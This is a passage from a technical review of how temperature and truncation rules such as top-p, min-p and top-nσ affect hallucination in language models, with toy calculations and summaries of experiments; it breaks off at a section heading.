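Smoothing distorts small probabilities far more than large ones. In the example, the model gives a token with a true probability of 50% a probability of 45%, an error of a tenth. It gives a one-in-a-million token 2.9 in a million, nearly three times too much, and a token that could never occur two in a million. Training data can do little to correct this. Distinguishing a one-in-a-million token from an impossible one would take millions of examples of the same context, and most contexts occur only once, although the model does pool evidence from similar ones.

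The model's design adds further error to the token probabilities. The model computes tens of thousands of token scores from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot set every token's probability independently. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) analyses this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, as one source of misplaced probability. The softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, also cannot give any token a probability of exactly zero.

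Smoothing may be less even than the mixture formula assumes. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Top-nσ* that most of the scores Llama 3 8B gave to its whole vocabulary followed a bell curve, with a few high scores far above it. Converting the scores to probabilities turns the bell curve into a log-normal distribution, in which some unsuitable tokens get much more probability than others. The general account still holds, but a uniform $Q$ only roughly describes the tail.

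### A toy case

Suppose that a model is about to write a surname. The right token has a probability of 0.90, and 100 wrong ones have 0.001 each. At temperature $T$, the chance of drawing a wrong surname is

$$\frac{100\cdot 0.001^{1/T}}{0.9^{1/T}+100\cdot 0.001^{1/T}}$$

The chance of sampling a wrong surname is then about 0.6% at a temperature of 0.7, 10% at 1.0 and 35% at 1.3. At temperature 1.0, the right surname is 900 times as likely as any particular wrong one. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises that ratio to about 16,600, and raising it to 1.3 cuts the ratio to 187. Even at 1.3, no single wrong surname has a probability above 0.35%, but there are enough of them to add up to 35%.

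Greedy decoding would pick the right surname every time, so all the errors in this example come from sampling.

### From one draw to a whole answer

The software can draw from the tail at every token, so the chance of at least one tail draw grows with the length of the answer, just as the chance of at least one wrong claim does. If the tail has a total probability of 0.1% at every step, a 200-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one tail draw. If the tail has 1%, the chance is 87%, and the answer contains two tail draws on average.

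The tail's total probability varies widely. It is tiny in the middle of a common phrase and larger at the start of a sentence, where thousands of tokens may be acceptable. It also depends on where one sets the tail's boundary, and some tokens below any boundary are good.

The chance of a false statement is lower still, because most tokens do not state a fact. If 20 of the 200 tokens are part of a name, a date or a number, the chance that at least one of them comes from the tail is about 2% with a tail of 0.1% and 18% with a tail of 1%.

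Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed how badly the effects of sampling unlikely tokens could accumulate in an early model. They had GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, continue 5,000 passages of web text for up to 200 tokens. They then measured the perplexity of the results, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing among at each step. Human text had a perplexity of 12.4 under the model. Text sampled from the full distribution had a perplexity of 22.7, so it was much less probable under the model than human writing. Holtzman and colleagues blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together receive too much probability. Unlikely tokens also created unusual contexts, which made the next predictions worse.

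Greedy decoding, by contrast, produced text that was too predictable. Its perplexity was 1.5, and 74% of the passages got stuck repeating a phrase, so people who wanted long, varied text from such models could not simply turn sampling off.

### Which unlikely tokens cause errors

Many tail draws do no harm. If the most probable next word is "large" and the software draws "sizeable", the sentence means the same.

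Some unlikely tokens lead to obvious nonsense. In one of Holtzman and colleagues' samples, GPT-2 describes a migration of "umidauda", apparently a species of bird. In another, it continues a prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes by describing talking cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". These passages are unsupported, but few readers would believe them.

An unlikely token is harmful when it makes a sentence false but leaves it fluent. For example, "Barack Obama was born in 1961" becomes false if the last digit is a 2, and nothing in the grammar or style shows the error. Such tokens also tend to be more probable than nonsense, since any digit fits after "196" and any surname fits after a first name.

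A harmless token can also lead to an error later in the sentence. Suppose a model knows the year someone was born but not the day. It can correctly finish "She was born in" with the year, but if it writes "on" instead of "in", it will probably have to guess the day. A grader who looks only at the false date would miss the earlier word choice that led to it.

### What the model does with a wrong token

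In pretraining, the model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates text, it predicts each token from a context that increasingly consists of its own output, including its mistakes.

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate the extreme case with a 5-gram model, a simple program that predicts each word from the previous four by counting phrases in a corpus. They smoothed its predictions with a uniform distribution and sampled text from it. The text was locally coherent until the program sampled a word that never followed the previous four in the corpus. The latest four words, which now included the unlikely one, did not occur together in the corpus either, so the program could predict only from the uniform distribution, and its output became a random list of words.

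A neural network handles unfamiliar text much better. After a wrong name, it usually writes a sensible sentence about the wrong person, which makes the error harder to notice.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether models elaborate on their mistakes with claims they would otherwise reject. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions, 500 each on whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The questions are hard to answer in a single step, yet ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered only 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 only 17%.

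The models always followed a wrong answer with a justification. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745. The researchers extracted claims like this and asked about each one in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because all the extracted claims were false and a model inclined to answer "No" would score well.

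Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, although their experiment is often cited as evidence about sampling. The first wrong "Yes" or "No" was therefore the model's most probable token. Error rates were similar when they sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. The results show how a model builds on a wrong token, however that token was chosen. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors, although one false step in the reasoning could still lead to others.

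A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that a model can give the correct fact but keeps making errors because of its first mistake. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers from three instruction-tuned models, replaced the first wrong fact in each, and had the model write the rest again. With the correct fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. When asked for the fact on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases.

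If an early error had been suppressing knowledge, restoring the truth should have helped more than inserting another falsehood. The two experiments probably got different results because they asked different kinds of questions. A model can check a multiplication or reread a list of flights, so it can often recognise a false claim about either. Sadi and colleagues asked about obscure facts that the models had mostly not learned, so the models usually had no better answer to give.

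Errors in the context can also make a model less accurate on other kinds of tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports experiments that varied how many of a model's earlier steps in a long task were wrong. The more of them were wrong, the less accurate the next step was, and larger models showed this effect too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

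*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers earlier in a conversation can mislead models even on problems where they are initially confident. If confidence protected a model, it should still solve the problems it solved reliably without those errors. But after two errors, the correlation between GPT-4.1's success rates on each problem with and without the errors was only 0.13. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so confidence seems to have protected those two models more.

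*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of snowballing in long factual answers, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. In the largest model, it was 1.71 times as likely.

The largest model was less likely than the smallest to make an unsupported claim, whether or not the previous claim was supported, although the paper's title suggests that larger models are less reliable. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. Multiplying these rates by the two factors gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the rate rose more in the largest model. Chakrabarti counted only answers that contained both kinds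 of claim, to limit the influence of difficult topics. Neighbouring claims can still be about the same poorly known detail, so some of the association may not be due to snowballing.

The study also compared each model with a larger one, token by token. At the first unsupported claim, the smaller model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the larger model both rose. The uncertainty halved within one token, while the disagreement took three to five tokens to halve. Because uncertainty falls so quickly after a wrong token, a detector that measures only uncertainty is likely to miss later claims that build on that token.

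### Rules for removing the tail

If $K$ is the set of tokens that a truncation rule keeps, the software rescales their probabilities to sum to one:

$$p'_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in K}p_j}\quad\text{for } i\in K$$

The four best-known rules determine $K$ differently. In the table, $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability, $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $z_{\max}$ is the highest score, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary.

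| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Common setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k | The $k$ most probable tokens | $k=40$ |
| Top-p (nucleus sampling) | The smallest set of most probable tokens with $\sum p_i \ge p$ | $p=0.9$ or $0.95$ |
| Min-p | Every token with $p_i \ge p_{\text{base}}\cdot p_{\max}$ | $p_{\text{base}}=0.05$ to $0.1$ |
| Top-nσ | Every token with $z_i \ge z_{\max}-n\sigma$ | $n=1$ |

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because no fixed $k$ suits every context. Thousands of tokens are acceptable after "The", so a small $k$ makes the text bland. Only one or two tokens are acceptable in the middle of a set phrase, so a $k$ of 40 lets in dozens of bad ones. With $p$ at 0.95, GPT-2's text had a perplexity of 13.1, close to the 12.4 of human text, and rarely got stuck in a loop.

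Applied to the toy case after temperature, the rules leave these chances of drawing a wrong surname:

| Rule | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No truncation | 0.6% | 10% | 35% |
| Top-k, $k=40$ | 0.2% | 4% | 17% |
| Top-p, $p=0.95$ | 0% | 5% | 31% |
| Min-p, $p_{\text{base}}=0.05$ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-nσ, $n=1$ | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the right surname has a probability of 90%. With a setting of 0.95, top-p keeps the most likely surnames until their probabilities total at least 95%, so it also keeps 50 wrong ones. A setting of 0.9 would have removed all the wrong surnames. At temperature 0.7, the right surname has a probability of 99.4%, so top-p at 0.95 keeps only that one. At temperature 1.3, the right surname has a probability of only 65%, and top-p keeps 86 wrong ones to reach 95%.

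Min-p removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction, here 5%, of the most likely token's. At temperature 1, the right surname has a probability of 90%, so the cutoff is 4.5%, far above the 0.1% of each wrong surname. At 1.3, the cutoff is 3.3% and each wrong surname has 0.35%, so min-p still removes them all. Above a temperature of about 2.3, each of the 100 wrong surnames has more than 5% of the right one's probability, so they all pass the cutoff and the chance of an error jumps to 83%.

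Top-nσ has no such limit. Dividing every score by the temperature scales the highest score and the standard deviation equally, so the rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature. In the toy case, the wrong surnames are ten standard deviations below the right one.

With top-p and min-p, two systems with identical settings can also have different error rates if one truncates before applying the temperature and the other truncates after. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) explains that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, truncates first by default. In the toy case at temperature 1.3, truncating first would reduce top-p's error from 31% to 21%.

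*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates min-p with a real distribution. The prompt describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At a temperature of 3, that probability drops to 34.4%. Top-p raises it only to 38.2%, while min-p raises it to 80.9% and leaves "sunlight" as the only alternative.

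The toy case makes all these rules look more effective than they are, because it has many wrong tokens, each with a tiny probability. If the right surname instead has a probability of 90% and a single plausible wrong one has the other 10%, top-k with $k=40$, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 all keep the wrong surname, and the error rate at temperature 1 stays at 10%. The rules were designed to remove scattered, unlikely tokens, so they can miss a single wrong token with a fairly high probability.

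### What truncation removes by mistake

A rule that deletes unlikely tokens also deletes some correct ones. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96% after "Donald" at the start of a document. Top-p at 0.95 therefore deletes every other surname, so the model can't begin a document with the full name of another Donald. They warn that truncation may make it harder for models to write about names that are already rare.

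Hewitt and colleagues proposed eta-sampling, which removes a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to how evenly the model has spread its probability. When people judged which ending better fitted a long document, they preferred eta-sampling to top-p by 53% to 40%. But with a prompt that listed countries and their capitals, top-p left only the correct capital, while eta-sampling allowed others. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that top-p may be better for answering questions.

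Their rule also assumes that the model's estimates are better where many tokens are plausible, which they call their most tenuous assumption. The assumption is reasonable at the start of a sentence, but doubtful when a model spreads its probability over many dates because it hasn't learned the right one.

Finlayson and colleagues proved when a probability threshold removes every impossible token, meaning every token whose true probability is zero. If the model never understates a token's log-probability by more than $\delta$, each token keeps at least a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability. Since the probabilities sum to one, the model can add at most $1-e^{-\delta}$ to any token's probability. A rule that removes every token at or below that level therefore removes all the impossible ones.

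With $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is 4.9%. The rule would also remove every valid token with a probability of 4.9% or less, which in an open context could be nearly all of them. Nobody knows $\delta$ for a real model, so people choose thresholds by trial. The guarantee also covers only tokens that could never occur in real text. People have written that the capital of Australia is Sydney, so the guarantee does not cover removing "Sydney".

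Every threshold depends on the model's ranking of tokens, so if a wrong token has more probability than the right one, no threshold can remove the wrong token and keep the right one.

### Sampling rules designed to reduce false statements

Top-p was designed to produce readable text. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) studied how it affects accuracy. They had base models continue thousands of true and false sentences and compared the continuations with Wikipedia. Their measures included the share of named entities (people, places, dates and so on) that did not appear in the relevant article, and the share of continuations that a classifier judged to be supported by Wikipedia.

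Greedy decoding produced fewer unsupported names than top-p but far more repetition. To get some of the benefits of both, the researchers devised factual-nucleus sampling, which lowers $p$ as a sentence goes on. For the $t$-th token of a sentence,

$$p_t=\max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast the threshold falls and $\omega$ is its lowest value. With $p=0.9$, $\lambda=0.9$ and $\omega=0.3$, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onward. At 0.3, any token with at least 30% of the probability is the only one left if it ranks first. The threshold returns to 0.9 at the next sentence. The reasoning is that the start of a sentence can go almost anywhere, while its end has to agree with what the start has said. "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot be false, but the next few words can.

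The results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, continuing true sentences, were:

| Decoding | Names not in the article | Continuations supported | Continuations stuck repeating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling got most of the accuracy of greedy decoding with much less repetition. But the table also shows that many errors don't come from random sampling. Greedy decoding removed only about a quarter of the unsupported names, reducing them from 52.4% to 39.9%. In the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, it removed 37%, reducing them from 33.3% to 20.9%. In one of the remaining errors, the largest model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes novels for a similar audience, instead of Nicholas Sparks.

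These proportions are rough because a true name counts as an error if it is missing from the article, and repetitive text has less room for new names. Lee and colleagues tested base models from 2022, not assistants.

A token's position in the sentence is only a rough guide to where random sampling is likely to produce an unsupported statement. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tries to predict this risk at each token. A model may spread its probability widely because it lacks a fact, such as who wrote a film, or because the next sentence could begin in many good ways. The two distributions can look the same, so the method compares models of different sizes to distinguish them. If larger models concentrate their probability more at that point, the smaller model is missing information. If models of all sizes spread it equally widely, there are probably many good ways to continue.

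They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the distribution flattens. A small model with 70 million parameters learns to predict how entropy falls with size in the Pythia family of models, and extrapolates to a model of infinite size. The gap between the current model's predicted entropy $e$ and the extrapolated value $z$ sets the threshold for top-p:

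$$p=\exp\!\left(-\frac{e-z}{T}\right)$$

The setting $T$ trades accuracy against variety and is separate from the sampling temperature. At $T=2$, a gap of zero gives a threshold of 1, which removes nothing. A gap of 1 gives 0.61, and a gap of 2 gives 0.37.

REAL sampling finds some of the risky tokens, but nearly all the errors remained when it was tested on a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters. The share of names missing from Wikipedia fell from 40.2% under top-p to 38.9%, with nearly the same variety of text, and the share of supported continuations rose from 7.9% to 9.4%. People rated its factual accuracy higher than top-p's in 26% of comparisons and lower in 20.5%. That difference was not statistically significant, although they preferred its text overall. Adding contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are more probable under a large model than under a small one, raised the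 supported share to 11.4%. At some settings, REAL sampling was slightly more accurate than greedy decoding.

The sampling rules that spread most widely afterwards had other aims. Nguyen and colleagues designed min-p to keep text coherent at high temperatures, and popular open-source software such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM soon included it. Tang and colleagues aimed to preserve accuracy in reasoning. In a reanalysis that La Rosa cites, min-p's gains were indistinguishable from those of the other rules when each was tested with the same number of settings. Two rules from 2026, p-less sampling and Min-k, choose tokens in a way that doesn't change with temperature, but their creators did not test whether this helps at the temperatures that deployed systems use.

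In 2026, Chakrabarti again compared models of different sizes, this time using a real larger model instead of an extrapolated one. Whenever the two models disagreed strongly, the software reduced the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was far from its average, while keeping that average unchanged. The smaller model then finished the answer. Across six models from three families, the best setting for each model reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%.

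That is a much larger effect than REAL sampling had, and it suggests that the choice among candidate tokens matters a lot once an answer has started to go wrong. Some of the effect may come from reporting only the best of several settings. The larger model also guides the choice of tokens, so the method may add knowledge as well as remove randomness. Anyone who can run the larger model could have it write the answer instead.

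## Experiments with temperature and truncation

If draws from the tail cause hallucinations, removing the tail should lower the hallucination rate, and flattening the distribution should raise it. Researchers can test both predictions by giving a model the same questions at different decoding settings. Temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0 matter most for ordinary use. La Rosa lists some common defaults as of July 2026: 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 for the program llama.cpp, and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs.

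### Word problems and multiple-choice questions

La Rosa ran thirteen open-weight models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. For ten of the models, La Rosa compared eight decoding settings: greedy decoding, sampling without truncation, four truncation rules (top-k, top-p, min-p and top-nσ) applied after the temperature, and top-p and min-p applied before it. Each task had 50 questions, and each model answered every question three times at each sampling setting. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, with a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro.

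When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 under plain sampling, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The extra failures in the six models were responses that hit the token limit or contained no readable answer, so they do not confirm the second prediction. The share of such responses rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that stated a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 48% correct to 10%, and the share of its responses that hit the limit rose from 11% to 86%. One of these responses began with a sensible plan for an accounting problem and ended in strings such as "H sieve Con Palette sediment conduit France called coaching".

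Sampling from the tail did cause this damage. At temperature 1.3, every truncation rule improved the fragile models' accuracy, and the best rule for each model and task brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7. But the unlikely tokens mostly turned responses into nonsense that no reader would mistake for an answer.

The flat share of wrong answers is slightly misleading, because far fewer responses reached an answer. La Rosa therefore compared the accuracy of finished responses with that of greedy decoding on the same questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and OLMo 3 7B, the finished MMLU-Pro responses were about as accurate as greedy decoding. They were 16 points less accurate for Hermes 3 8B and 21 points less accurate for Mistral 7B, which was not among the fragile models. At temperature 0.7, the gap for both models had been only 4 or 5 points. In those two models, a higher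 temperature seems to have produced more wrong answers that were still readable, as well as more nonsense.

Truncation made little difference at the temperatures people normally use. Six models that kept their accuracy were also tested with the truncation rules, and none of the rules improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. Almost all of the 96 comparisons were within 3 points of zero, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. The 95% upper bound on the largest gain was 9 points, so the results don't rule out a benefit of up to that size. This bound is loose, because four of the six models got only 6% to 10% of GSM8K questions wrong at temperature 1, and 9 points would be most or all of their errors. For a model that gets 38% of MMLU-Pro wrong, 9 points would be about a quarter of its errors.

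Llama 3.1 8B was the exception. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro had already fallen by 8 points at temperature 1, and min-p and top-nσ each raised it by about 11 points.

Greedy decoding removes every random draw, not just those from the tail. On GSM8K, it beat plain sampling at temperature 1 for all six stable models, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. The 1.8-point gain for Qwen2.5 7B is about a fifth of its errors, though a difference that small on 50 questions could easily be noise. On MMLU-Pro, greedy decoding was better for some models and worse for others.

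Neither task tests free recall. A GSM8K problem supplies the facts it requires, and MMLU-Pro lists the possible answers, so a model can't invent a surname or a date as its final answer. The 50 MMLU-Pro questions were all about business because the test file is sorted by subject. La Rosa repeated the temperature test on three models with questions from all 14 subjects, and Llama 3.1 8B again lost far more accuracy than the other two.

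### Questions about things absent from the documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured invention directly in a much larger experiment, testing 35 open-weight models on 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, wrote software that fills a database with made-up entities and facts, then uses templates to turn them into documents. Because the database contains every fact in the documents, the software can score the answers without a human or a language model as grader.

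Some questions are about entities that appear in none of the documents, and others are about a detail that a particular document omits. Any specific answer to a question about an absent entity is invented. Roig calls the error rate on both kinds of question the fabrication rate. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each.

The table gives the rates by document length. Each figure is for the temperature and hardware that gave the model its lowest rate, so ordinary use would produce more fabrication. The medians come from Roig's results for individual models.

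| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest rate | Median rate | Median for the 11 models tested at every length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.2% | 30.1% | 22.1% |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% |

Fabrication generally rose with length, but the size of the increase varied greatly between models. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 70% at 200,000, while Qwen3 Next 80B's rose only from 7% to 10%. Among the 11 models tested at all three lengths, the median rate hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled at 200,000.

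Roig compared the four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, but one of the higher temperatures gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%. Roig concludes from this that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

The count does not support that conclusion, because it compares one temperature with the best of three. If temperature had no effect and all four settings were equally likely to have the lowest figure, one of the three higher settings would be lowest about 75% of the time. One of them was lowest only 53% of the time, so zero did better than expected. But this isn't good evidence for zero, because repeated runs at zero are nearly identical. Averaging eight of them removes little noise, and a noisier figure is more likely to be the lowest or highest of the four by chance. The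 results are compatible with temperature having no consistent effect on fabrication.

The effect appears to be small in either direction. At 32,000 tokens, the fabrication rate of 28 of the 35 models at their most accurate setting was within one percentage point of their lowest rate at any setting. The largest gap was 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B. Some models do fabricate more when sampling. DeepSeek V3.1's rate at 128,000 tokens was 7.7% at temperature 0 and 9.8% at temperature 1.

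Sampling can also reduce fabrication, even though temperature doesn't change what the model has learned. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about things that don't exist. On 30 of them, it has a 60% chance of inventing an answer and a 40% chance of saying that the documents don't mention the subject. On the other 70, the chance of an invention is 10%. If greedy decoding picks the likelier response each time, it produces 30 inventions. Sampling at temperature 1 produces an average of 18 from the first group and 7 from the second, for a total of 25. If the chance in the second group were 20% instead, sampling would produce 32. The net effect depends on how many questions the model is close to getting right and how many it is close to getting wrong.

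A clearer drawback of temperature zero was that some responses never ended. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B reached the output limit in 14% of its responses at temperature zero, compared with 2% at temperature 1. Once repeating a phrase becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps repeating it. If the scoring software counts an endless response to a question about an absent entity as an error, these loops also inflate the fabrication rate at temperature zero. The effect would be small at 32,000 tokens, where most models rarely looped.

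Temperature also had little effect in two smaller experiments with supplied text. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-nano produced an average of 2.48 detected hallucinations at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1 when rewriting personal documents. The counts imply only 25 documents per setting, and the standard deviations were larger than the averages, so the drop may be due to chance. In *MemoReason* (2026), which tests reasoning over supplied text, OLMo 3 7B answered 69.7% of the factual questions correctly at temperature 0 and 69.4% at 0.5.

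### Experiments in which hallucinations increased

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect described in the second prediction. The researchers wrote 95 prompts that begin a list of facts, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", and had models continue them. The rings have only five colours, so a model that lists 25 has to repeat itself or name colours that aren't there. The researchers counted a false item as a hallucination the first time it appeared and as a repetition after that.

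The researchers generated five continuations per prompt at each of several temperatures, mainly with base models. As the temperature rose, Pythia 12B repeated itself less, produced more hallucinations and gave fewer correct facts. The same trend appeared in other models and with top-p sampling. They suggest that sampling skips some facts that the model rates as only slightly more likely than the alternatives. If the first token of a correct fact has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling at temperature 1 picks a different token about half the time.

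The fall in correct facts is good evidence that sampling can displace knowledge the model has. The rise in hallucinations is harder to interpret, because many of the places in these lists have no correct answer left. Greedy decoding fills them with repetitions, which don't count as hallucinations. Sampling breaks the repetition, so the model fills more of them with new false items. An assistant that could stop after the fifth colour would not have to fill them. The models still hallucinated when Ivgi and colleagues tried prompts that did not specify a number of items, but that experiment compared models of different sizes rather than temperatures.

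Their example also doesn't necessarily involve the tail. The 49% of draws that miss the correct token might go to a single other likely token, which no ordinary truncation rule would remove, or to thousands of unlikely ones. The same trend appeared with top-p, which suggests that at least some of the harm came from tokens that top-p keeps.

In *HalluDial*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested models in conversations where each reply had to rely on supplied information. At temperature 1, the share of replies containing a hallucination ranged from 2.8% for GPT-4o to 10.9% for Llama 2 7B. The rate stayed fairly stable at lower temperatures, then rose suddenly as the temperature increased.

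That sudden rise resembles the collapse in La Rosa's experiment, and some of it may have the same cause. Luo and colleagues had trained the grader, a model built on Llama 2 7B, to detect statements that the supplied information doesn't support. Garbled text isn't supported by anything, so the grader could well have labelled it a hallucination. Temperature made little difference in the stable part of the curve, which is more relevant to ordinary use.

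*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports slightly higher hallucination rates with sampling than with greedy decoding for a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that can read images. The rate was 34% with greedy decoding, 35% with epsilon-sampling, which removes tokens below a fixed probability, and 38% with eta-sampling. Both sampling methods remove the least likely tokens, so the extra errors must have come mainly from tokens likely enough to be kept.

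### Recalling facts from memory

Closed-book questions are closest to the birthday and surname examples, where a single wrong token makes an answer false. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 8,000 such questions from two sets, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. Every model's accuracy fell on both sets as temperature rose. The Llama 3 8B base model answered 59.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly at temperature 0.1 and 33.6% at 2.0.

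This confirms that a flat enough distribution damages recall, but most of the range lies outside normal use. Cacioli considers the fall consistent with earlier research that found no significant effect at moderate temperatures. The grading also adds some uncertainty. A program compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and a human check found that it missed 30% of the correct answers, often because they were too wordy. Cacioli argues that this affects every temperature equally, since the same questions produce the same wordy answers. That is doubtful, because the study's main finding is that temperature changes the answers. If answers are wordier at 2.0, the program will miss more of the correct ones.

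Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, provide the best test within the normal range. They wrote 1,094 questions about facts on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. To find facts that models would rarely have seen, they used web pages that developers usually filter out of training data. A model recalls a fact completely if it gives every accepted answer, and partially if it gives at least one. It fails if it gives no accepted answer or adds a wrong one.

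The researchers ran four models at temperatures 0 and 1 and kept all other settings the same. The truncation column lists the rules they used for each model.

| Model | Truncation | Failed recall at temperature 1 | Failed recall at temperature 0 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 27.8% | 26.7% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 23.0% | 22.7% | −0.4 |
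| GPT-OSS 120B | None | 24.4% | 23.0% | −1.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 29.5% | 30.4% | +0.9 |

On average, greedy decoding lowered the failure rate from 26.2% to 25.7%, a reduction of about 2% in the number of failures. It helped GPT-OSS most, but even there it removed only about 6% of the failures. GPT-OSS was the only one of the four models that sampled from the whole distribution, so this result matches the first prediction, but with only one such model the match could be a coincidence.

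The differences are too small to separate from chance. If 15% of the questions changed between success and failure from one setting to the other, the 95% margin on each difference would be about 2.3 points. For GPT-OSS, the true reduction could then be as large as 3.7 points, or 15% of its failures. Failed recall also differs somewhat from the share of wrong answers because it includes abstentions, and the models were instructed to abstain when they could not answer. All four models are post-trained and reasoned before answering, which may have let them correct errors introduced by sampling.

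### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when results are compared by temperature range. Of the six fragile models in La Rosa's experiment, five lost most of their accuracy on MMLU-Pro between 1.0 and 1.3 rather than between 0.7 and 1.0. Cacioli's most striking figure comes from a temperature of 2.0. The harm can remain slight across the usual range and grow quickly above it, so an experiment that stops at 1.0 may miss a collapse that would appear by 2.0.

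Response length matters too. The models La Rosa tested wrote about twice as many tokens on MMLU-Pro as on GSM8K. When La Rosa raised the temperature in steps to 2.0, all three models in that test collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K.

The experiments do not all label garbled text the same way. La Rosa's grading program usually counted it as having no answer on MMLU-Pro. On GSM8K, the program fell back on the last number in the response, and because garbled text usually contains a number, it marked the response wrong. Cacioli's program would also mark garbled text wrong. A hallucination rate can therefore rise with temperature even if the number of believable falsehoods does not.

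The effect of sampling also depends on what the model can do instead of inventing something. In Roig's experiment, the model could say that the documents didn't mention something, and sampling sometimes produced that answer when the most probable response was an invention. In the lists that Ivgi and colleagues used, the main alternative to a new false item was a repetition, and sampling made repetitions less common. Their base models could also stop, but seldom did. When asked about made-up people and works, the Pythia models never abstained.

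Post-training affects how much a model's performance drops at higher temperatures. Hermes 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model and differ only in post-training. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. Results from one model may therefore not carry over to another built on the same base model. La Rosa did not test base models, so this comparison can't show whether post-training in general makes models more stable.

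### How much of the hallucination rate comes from the tail

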